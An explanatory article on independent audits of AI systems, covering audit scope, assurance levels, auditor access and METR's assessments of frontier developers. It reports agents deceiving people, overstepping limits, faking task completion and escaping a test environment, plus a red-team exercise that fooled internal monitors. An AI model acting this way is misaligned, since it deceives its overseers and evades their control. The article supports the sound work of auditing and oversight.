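# Independent audits of AI systems: scope, frequency, auditor independence and whether failure should pause deployment

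## What is an independent audit of an AI system?

In an independent audit of an AI system, an outside organisation checks the system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Most of the vocabulary comes from accounting. The auditee is the company whose system or practices the auditor examines. The audit criteria are the law, standard or company promise against which the auditor judges. Evidence is whatever the auditor gathers to make that judgement, such as test results, internal records and staff interviews. The audit opinion is the auditor's formal conclusion, such as positive, positive with comments, or negative.

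In one hypothetical audit, an outside firm checks whether a vendor's software scores job applicants in compliance with a law against discrimination in hiring. In another, an outside firm checks whether a company that offers the public a chatbot built on a large language model carried out the safety tests promised in its published policy. The hiring audit concerns a single product with a single purpose, while the chatbot audit concerns a model with many uses and the conduct of its maker, a frontier developer (a company that builds general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art).

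*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The audit is meant to provide assurance that the company's statements are accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter about the audit criteria, which must be public and must let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit. By that test, an auditor could not take on the question of whether a chatbot is safe, but could determine whether the company tested the model for help with cyberattacks before release, as its policy says it will.

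A positive opinion therefore means less than many readers assume. Financial auditors speak of an "expectations gap" because the public takes a clean audit as a guarantee against fraud, which is more than the auditor agreed to provide. A positive opinion on the hiring tool would mean that the evidence the firm saw met the criteria it applied, not that the tool picks good employees.

### How an audit differs from other checks

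An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, the firm examining the chatbot might give it two hundred hacking exercises and count how many it solves. The count becomes audit evidence when the firm compares it with a criterion, such as the level of hacking skill at which the company's policy requires extra safeguards. Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which testers act as attackers and look for ways to make the system misbehave. It can find flaws that no checklist covers, but its results depend heavily on the testers' skill.

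In practice, audits and evaluations are not always distinct. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of what the reviewers call system integration audits, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that the criteria varied widely. Over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. The reviewers concluded that such work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

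Certification is a formal statement that a product or company meets a standard. An audit may lead to certification, but many audits end instead in an opinion with reservations.

Internal audits are harder to classify. *AI auditing* (2024) counts an examination by a company's own employees as an audit, provided they are adequately separate from the team that built the system. Brundage and colleagues consider such teams useful but not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) apply an older convention to AI that distinguishes three types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires examines it, as when a public agency has a facial recognition system checked before buying it. A third-party audit is done by an organisation that neither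 built nor bought the system and has no stake in the result, and only this type is independent in the sense used here. However, Raji and colleagues think a nominally third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one if the audited organisation picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

In a government inspection, the regulator sends the examiner. In the United States, for example, a regulator selects and pays the inspectors of nursing homes, who visit the premises and read clinical records. Raji and colleagues class this as a third-party scheme, the type furthest from self-assessment. Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing of frontier developers to private organisations, because governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts. Governments would set the ground rules and punish negligent auditors.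 Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and so have an interest in this arrangement, but the staffing problem is real.

### The steps of an audit

Brundage and colleagues describe how audits should run, using a workflow adapted from auditing in other fields. The workflow suits both the hiring tool and the chatbot. They say that frontier auditing in the full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

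An audit starts with scoping, in which the auditor and auditee agree by contract which system will be examined, which criteria apply, what falls outside the audit and who is responsible for what. Raji and colleagues recommend asking whether the system breaks a particular provision of a particular law, rather than a question as loose as "Is there bias?" A company can also influence the result during scoping without altering the evidence. In the "cooperative audit" of Pymetrics, a vendor of hiring software, the company helped to frame the questions. A sound contract lets the auditor widen the inquiry when something unexpected turns up.

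Next the two sides agree on what the auditor can access. For the hiring tool, the auditor may need the scoring software and the records of past applicants. For the chatbot, the auditor could need the model, the company's own test results, the documents behind the decision to release it, and time with the staff who made that decision. The company may show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

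The auditor then gathers evidence by reading documents, interviewing people and running tests. The auditor has to make sure that the tested system is the one customers use, with the same settings. The tests must also resemble real use, because a hiring tool that looks fair on made-up CVs may treat real ones differently. The company should promise not to train its model on the auditor's test questions, since the model would then score well because it had already seen them.

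During analysis, the auditor compares the evidence with each criterion, forms an opinion, and keeps records full enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps. Brundage and colleagues suggest writing down the questions, measures and pass marks before any results come in, which makes it harder to change the standard afterwards.

The audited company sees a draft of the report before it is final. If the firm examining the hiring tool counted some applicants as rejected when they had withdrawn, the vendor should be able to point that out. It should also be able to supply missing context and object to preliminary conclusions, but not to bargain over the auditor's opinion. To prevent such bargaining, Brundage and colleagues would limit the company's comments to set points in the process, record them, and send unresolved disagreements to a procedure such as arbitration.

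The audit report should state the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the assurance level (how much confidence the conclusion deserves), the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning and the recommendations. The company's board gets the full text, and the public may get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An audit of HireVue, another vendor of hiring software, shows what to avoid. Raji and colleagues recount that HireVue commissioned the audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled the scope, passed all public communication through its own publicity channels and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results.

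Follow-up is the easiest step to leave out. Someone has to check whether the vendor corrected the scoring, or whether the chatbot company ran the tests it had missed. The auditor should also state the conditions under which its opinion holds, because the chatbot may change after the audit.

### Why outsiders want audits

A developer knows far more about its system than the people who use it or live with its decisions. An employer who buys the hiring tool sees only a list of scores, and a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. Neither can tell how the tool performs across thousands of other people, and few employers could find out even if the vendor gave them the software. One credible audit can inform all of them, and it costs less than having each buyer investigate alone.

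Brundage and colleagues would welcome developers publishing more of the evidence for their claims, but think publication alone cannot be enough. Some of the evidence is trade secrets or customers' data. Some would help attackers, and companies already withhold details of how a model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Much of the rest requires an expert to interpret. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had proposed the same solution six years earlier, which was to give an outside auditor secured access to the private material to check whether the developer's claims are accurate.

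The alternative to an independent audit is to trust developers to assess themselves. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, observed that self-assessors may be more forgiving than outsiders. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company that wants to launch a product soon also decides whether it is safe to launch, so its safety staff can feel pushed to narrow their questions or sign off early. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification.

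They also cite Enron and Wirecard, but both companies had outside auditors. Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and Raji and colleagues report a widespread view that the fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. The record of other industries therefore supports outside scrutiny, but only if the auditor could withstand losing the client.

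There is less direct evidence from AI. Brundage and colleagues point to government institutes in Britain and the United States that tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. These were evaluations, so they show the value of outside scrutiny more than the value of audits specifically. An outside test can also give a company credibility it has not earned. As Raji and colleagues note, the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. At the time, the company faced legal action over how it had collected its face data.

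### Where the idea came from

The companies had not asked for the early examinations. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the example of an audit by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) then tested three commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph, in *Gender Shades*. They had found that two standard collections of test faces were about 80 and 86 per cent lighter-skinned, so they assembled a balanced one. The systems misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women in the new collection and at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men.

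Publishing audit results seems to have led companies to reduce their errors. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that within seven months all three companies named in the original study (IBM, Microsoft and Megvii) had released new versions, and that their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named, had error rates of 31.37 and 22.50 per cent on the same group. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers five companies and has no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos. *Saving Face* (2020) added some support, reporting that Amazon, which had by then been publicly tested too, had almost closed its gap in gender classification. It also reported that companies may improve only on the tasks for which outsiders have publicly tested them.

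Raji and colleagues note that such work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing. The testers had no agreed criteria and no privileged access. The non-profit ForHumanity set out to supply the criteria through its *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, which it dates to 2016. Its founder described the plan in a blog post (Carrier, 2019) in *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation*. The model was financial accounting, where common rules drawn up in the 1970s later became compulsory for listed companies. Volunteers would draft rules on ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity, and a company would be either compliant or non-compliant with each one. A company that fell short would get time to fix the problems and would publicly fail the audit if it did not.

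*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), by Falco, Shneiderman, Carrier and colleagues, applied the same name and the same binary rules to automated systems on which lives depend. It called for a risk assessment before a system goes into use, an audit trail like an aircraft's flight recorder, and adherence to each jurisdiction's rules.

Yes-or-no rules leave little room for fudging. NTIA records a similar suggestion from one commenter, that if auditors are to be liable for false assurance, their questions should be as close to yes or no as possible. But such an audit omits anything that can't be reduced to a yes-or-no rule. Carrier openly accepted this limit and proposed requiring disclosure where no rule could settle the matter. That may be tolerable for the hiring tool, but for a chatbot whose most serious risks nobody yet measures well, the audit could omit what outsiders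 most want to know.

Later work moved away from fixed rules. In 2022, Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes across industries and argued that whether an audit achieves anything depends on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens afterwards. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues applied this argument to frontier developers. They proposed that auditors examine whole companies as well as models, and rely on expert judgement where there are no settled criteria.

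In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was no standard for a rigorous AI audit. Six companies have since promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The underlying accord also does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells such assessments, criticised this gap in *Schellman CEO*.

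People disagree about four aspects of AI audits. The first is scope, which can range from a single model to everything its developer does. The second is frequency, since annual audits may be too infrequent for a model that changes every few weeks. The third is independence, especially when the company being audited pays the auditor or gives the auditor space in its offices. The fourth is whether a company that fails or refuses an audit may continue to deploy its system.

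## What should an audit cover?

An auditor can examine a model, the product that runs on it, one use of that product, or the whole company. For a chatbot, the model is the trained network that produces text. The product adds written instructions, filters that block some requests, and tools such as web search. One use might be an employer asking the chatbot to rank CVs. An audit of the whole company would also cover its unreleased models, its security, the managers who decide what to release, and its own use of AI, such as the agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that its staff use to write code.

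The choice matters more for the chatbot than for the hiring tool. An auditor who tests only the model will miss that an employer trusts its rankings too much, while one who visits only the employer will miss that a thief could copy the model.

### Three layers

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) was an early proposal to audit at three levels and pass the results of each to the others.

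A governance audit examines the developer. The auditor reviews how the developer manages risk, assembles a chronological record of how it made the model, and maps who is responsible for what. The auditor needs access to premises, documents, staff and training data. A model audit comes after the initial training, before anyone adapts the model for a product. The auditor tests things such as performance, resistance to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how easily an attacker could extract private training data. An application audit examines a product that uses the model. The auditor checks whether the product's purpose is legal and within the uses the model's developer allows, then assesses how the product affects people, before launch and continuously afterwards. Access to inputs and outputs is usually enough for this audit.

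Each layer of auditing covers questions the others can't settle. A model auditor may find that the training data reflect old prejudices, but what counts as unlawful discrimination varies by country and setting, so biased hiring should be assessed in the application audit. Mökander and colleagues argue that auditing applications alone is not enough, because some problems, such as where the training data came from, are best dealt with at the source. They would make governance and model audits obligatory for all developers and use application audits more selectively. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly divides the work of a company's own auditors into model, system and governance audits.

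The 2023 scheme has no separate layer for how a developer uses its own models internally. Its governance auditors would check the safeguards on high-risk projects that a developer prefers not to discuss publicly, but the applications it covers are mainly products that other firms build. Brundage and colleagues, writing three years later, take the company as the starting point for deciding what an audit should cover.

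### Which risks

Brundage and colleagues would limit audits of frontier developers to harms directly traceable to something the company did or failed to do. They sort these harms into four categories. Intentional misuse occurs when a malicious person uses the system to cause harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Unintended system behaviour occurs when the system does something neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files or resisting human control. Information security covers theft and sabotage, including theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Emergent social phenomena are harms from people's interactions with AI that involve neither misuse nor malfunction, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

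They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The only incidents the list didn't cover either involved no frontier system, as with Waymo's self-driving cars, or did little harm. That is mildly reassuring, though the database can't show whether the list covers disasters that have not happened yet. The list deliberately omits slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. It also leaves a model's behaviour in particular high-risk settings to separate, sector-specific assessments.

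Auditors have firmer criteria for some of these categories than for others. Brundage and colleagues judge that company policies, the frontier AI laws of California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all fully cover information security. They find that the two state laws do not cover emergent social phenomena at all, and that the other documents cover them only in part. An auditor checking whether a chatbot makes its users dependent might therefore have no rule to judge it against.

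### Mistaking a part for the whole

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing whole companies mainly to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which someone mistakes an auditor's correct conclusion about one part for a conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen, which the chatbot can illustrate.

Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved system. For example, a company's public chatbot might pass every test while its engineers use a version without the filters and a government customer has another with looser rules. The audit's finding would be true of the public version but would not apply to the other two.

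Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but the filters, tools or other parts of the system around it change. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot in March, and in April the company relaxes a filter and adds a tool that lets the chatbot send emails. The same model can now do damage it couldn't before.

A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. The chatbot may refuse to write a complete piece of malicious software but help with each harmless-looking component in a separate conversation. Assessing parts separately can overstate risk too, because a model that behaves badly in isolation may pose little risk behind strong controls.

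The last error is boundary mismatch, in which the auditor checks the security of the wrong perimeter. The chatbot's public interface might have good logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring while the servers that hold the weights are poorly protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies.

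They accept that an auditor may examine a single component, provided the report relates its conclusions to the whole company and lists the assumptions this requires. The lead auditor should combine evidence about models and systems, governance, and computing hardware. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for its computing power may have trained or used a model it never showed the auditor.

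### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means that the auditor is more certain of the conclusion. It doesn't mean that the company is safer, since an auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
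|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

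The costs are loose estimates, which Brundage and colleagues describe as highly uncertain.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system. Access to the model is mostly black-box, meaning the auditor sends prompts and sees the outputs, but can also try several versions and turn some filters off. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, does some red-teaming, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews key staff. This can uncover glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, and abilities that standard tests bring out, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, but not abilities that take great skill to elicit. The auditor also takes most of the company's statements on trust, so it can't uncover anything the company hides. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new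 kinds of cyberattack. Fortune (2026) likened this level to the external evaluations that AI companies already undergo.

An AAL-2 auditor examines one or more systems and the company's wider practices, relying mainly on first-hand evidence. The auditor has grey-box access, which shows some of the model's internals. The company provides records of decisions and past incidents, samples of its training logs, and its safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use). The auditor interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's own evaluations, looks for signs that the model hides its abilities during tests, and confirms that customers get the same model that was tested. Such an audit can expose negligence, cherry-picked results, and rules that staff ignore. It will miss sophisticated fraud and problems in whatever the auditor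 did not sample. The auditor might conclude that the company's capability tests gave the same results when repeated, and that the company followed its own release procedure.

From AAL-3 upwards, auditors no longer assume that the company is honest, and everything is in scope. They have full (white-box) access to the internals of every model and review major decisions as managers make them. Software continuously monitors the models and how the company uses its computing power. This should catch most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but not deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves collusion among several parties. The auditors might conclude, for example, that they can see all major training runs and that the computing records show no hidden ones above an agreed size.

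AAL-4 draws on arms control and is meant to convince even someone who expects the company to cheat. Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible in January 2026, but think it might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. Several separately chosen teams would carry out unannounced inspections, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. They could detect even fairly small secret training runs, but not a wholly new method of evasion. They might conclude, for example, that the company kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks.

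The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. One weakness of the scale is that it combines breadth with depth. At higher levels, an auditor sees more of the company and also examines each part in more detail, so an audit that examines a single question in depth has no obvious place on the scale.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

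METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the AI agents that the companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Testing public products could not have answered this question.

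Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which confidential facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

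METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Its *Progress Report* (2026), an update for donors, summarises what it found under each.

METR assessed the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

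METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The evidence on opportunity included an exercise inside Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent several weeks acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR judged that the most advanced models would find such an attempt very difficult, because they had to reason in writing to solve hard problems.

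METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. According to the *Progress Report*, the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months, so the finding is already a poor guide to the models of December 2026.

METR was unusually open about the limits of the exercise. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn without explanation until it approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR noted these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. The report lost some interesting supporting details this way.

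METR also acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions, and these omissions probably do little to weaken a finding about the industry as a whole. They matter more to a customer or regulator who wants to know about one company. For example, METR found that the monitoring systems varied in quality, but it gave readers little help in working out which companies had weak ones.

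The assessment covered four companies but only one danger from unintended behaviour. It did not examine whether criminals could misuse the models or whether users were becoming dependent on them. An audit can therefore cover a whole company without examining most of its risks.

### Has any audit reached the second level?

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. In it, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. No audit published since January 2026 appears to have claimed AAL-2, so one has to check candidate audits against the criteria for that level.

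The Frontier Risk Report meets some of these requirements, since it covered internal models and company practices and drew on a wide range of confidential information. But the assessment window was only a month, and METR relied on the companies' word for some important facts, including that they had not intentionally trained their models to make their reasoning look legible. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

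A closer candidate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team worked on it for 11 weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing staff surveys, staffing data, computing figures, and performance results for released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

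The length, documents and interviews fit AAL-2. The access to systems does not clearly fit, because Lorica reports that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The work also addressed one question, not the company's safety practices generally. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had already seen this evidence, but outsiders can't, so they have to trust METR's reading of it. The assessment is best described as deep in places but short of AAL-2 overall.

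In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This access could support an AAL-2 audit if METR examines several systems and checks the company's claims firsthand.

### Broad or narrow?

Narrow audits tend to give clearer answers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on the dangers of automating AI research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, it relied on a staff survey with weaknesses in its sample size and questions. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic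 can act on findings like these, and outsiders can check whether it does. The finding that a rogue deployment was plausible at four companies is harder to act on.

Broad audits are difficult partly because they lack criteria. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. She adds that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, so an auditor who asks such a question must rely on judgement. Mökander and colleagues accept this because they think that checking compliance with rules can't by itself provide adequate assurance about language models. They would combine it with open-ended investigation of risks. The lack of criteria is therefore a weak reason to avoid broad audits, though it is a reason not to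 report their results as a simple pass or fail.

The harder problem is finding the money and expert staff for an audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors primarily need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, since it can't audit work it doesn't understand. If he is right, widening an audit without adding specialists would mostly produce more documents.

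Still, narrow audits carry the greater danger, because a company can pass one while its main risk goes unexamined. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found the evidence generally clear. Even a perfect report on that model would have given little information about the other models Anthropic was using. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessments could overlook the most consequential sources of risk and the harms that most affect people.

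The most practical audit of a frontier developer would survey the whole company but examine only part of it in detail. The auditor would first list the company's models, internal uses, computing resources and main risks, which should cost far less than examining them all. The auditor would then examine the areas where a failure would do the most harm, and state in the report what had been left out. A chatbot's auditor could report that the public version had met the company's policy on cyberattack tests, but that nobody had yet examined the unfiltered version the company's engineers use.

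## How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor can judge only what the company lets it see. In August 2026, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), this was the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not test explanations of its behaviour on the model itself.

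### Inside and outside the model

Basic black-box access shows an auditor only the chatbot's answers, but the company can make it much more revealing without exposing the model's internals. It can supply a version that was never trained to refuse requests, switch off the filters, or share the model's written reasoning, which helps an auditor distinguish a chatbot that can't write an attack program from one that refuses to. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes all three as black-box access.

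Grey-box access also lets the auditor see some of the numbers inside the model, which may include the probability it assigns to each possible next word. The auditor can use these probabilities to estimate how often a rare answer would appear, instead of asking the same question thousands of times. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning as grey-box access. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further, in this case on examples the auditor chooses, and it can revive abilities that the developer's safety training suppressed but did not remove.

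With white-box access, the auditor can inspect all of the model's internals, including its weights and activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt). The auditor can then search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, or look for signs that the model is giving an answer it internally represents as false.

An auditor also needs documents and interviews to learn how the company behaved. Training records show what the model learned from, and whether that material included the auditor's test questions. Usage logs show which version customers received and what it did. The company's own test results show what its staff have already tested, so the auditor can test other things. Records of decisions, and interviews with the staff who made them, can reveal whether anyone raised a problem before release and, if so, why the company went ahead.

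A company's internal tests can give an auditor shallow or deep evidence, depending on how much the company shares. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. A company could instead hand over full test reports and transcripts, which would let the auditor check whether the tests were any good.

### Is black-box access enough?

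The debate over auditors' access took shape in 2024. By then, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access and a little documentation. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that this was too little in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor must guess which ones matter, and rare failures go undetected. An auditor who can only send prompts can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Most importantly, testing a finite set of prompts can reveal a failure but can't rule one out.

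Casper and colleagues illustrated this last point with a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect conversations in which the chatbot treats conservatives and liberals alike, but can't be sure that the rest are similar. An auditor with white-box access can check whether the model's internals represent the user's politics. If they don't, the auditor has much better grounds for saying that the chatbot won't flatter either group. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for reading a model's internals were imperfect, and they still are.

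"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" coined the term "outside-the-box" to describe access to documents, code, data and internal findings. Its best example is that researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. It yields concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any system design, and carries less risk for the company than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. They differ on where an auditor with little bargaining power should start. Cen and Alur seem right on this, because an auditor who had a full set of documents but could not query the chatbot would be relying on the company's account of it.

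Access has since improved, but unevenly. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that some evaluators could now read models' reasoning but often had only days to work. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In one to three weeks, an evaluator can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because there is no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators more access when the stakes are higher. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access would suit a large jump in ability or a release decision that depends on the result.

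### Access, data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published a paper on whether an auditor could make up for a lack of deeper access with more queries or more computing power.

Their method replaces the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. The probe receives only what an auditor with given access, data and compute would have. Access starts with the model's output alone, then adds its numerical scores, then its internal layers one at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output. Data is measured by the number of queries, and compute by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the probe. The researchers trained a probe 64 times for each combination of the three and recorded how well it did. They could then draw curves joining combinations that gave equally good audits.

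| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 | Data and compute |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 | Access |
| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | 100–3,000 per model | About 1,200–30,000 | Access to one internal layer |

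The classifiers were simple programs that gave a yes-or-no answer based on five pieces of information. The other four models are openly available large language models.

**The fairness gap.** The first task was to estimate the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the rates at which a system says yes to two groups:

gap = | share of group A receiving a yes − share of group B receiving a yes |

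Suppose the hiring tool recommends 60 of 200 women and 90 of 200 men. The shares are 0.30 and 0.45, so the gap is 0.15. This gap gives the auditor something specific to investigate, but it doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the two groups of applicants might differ in relevant ways.

An auditor who can't see all 400 results must sample them. With five women and five men, each share can only be a multiple of 0.2, and the typical sampling error in the gap is about 0.30, twice the size of the gap. The error falls to about 0.08 with 50 of each and about 0.05 with 100 of each. Seeing inside the tool would do little to help, because the gap is calculated from the tool's outputs.

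The experiment supported this. Except with the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. On average, the numerical score added 0.08, the last internal layer 0.06 and the first internal layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains raised the average to only about 0.69. That average includes probes with very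 little data, but even an auditor with full access should not expect to catch every swapped answer.

The third task was to detect lies in conversations where a language model judged simple factual statements, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instructions. Giving it the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. With the full set of conversations, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

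Results varied considerably across the four models. Using only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access that suited one model might not suit another. The probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, and on one kind it fell to about chance for two models. More training data often made this worse, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

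Goyal and colleagues call resources fungible when an auditor can trade some of one for more of another without loss of quality. In lie detection, an auditor with 3,000 conversations and no access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 conversations and one internal layer scored 0.92. Access to one layer therefore helped slightly more than having 30 times as many conversations. An auditor with both the layer and the 3,000 conversations scored 0.98. In the manipulation task, however, no number of yes-or-no answers could replace access to the model's internals.

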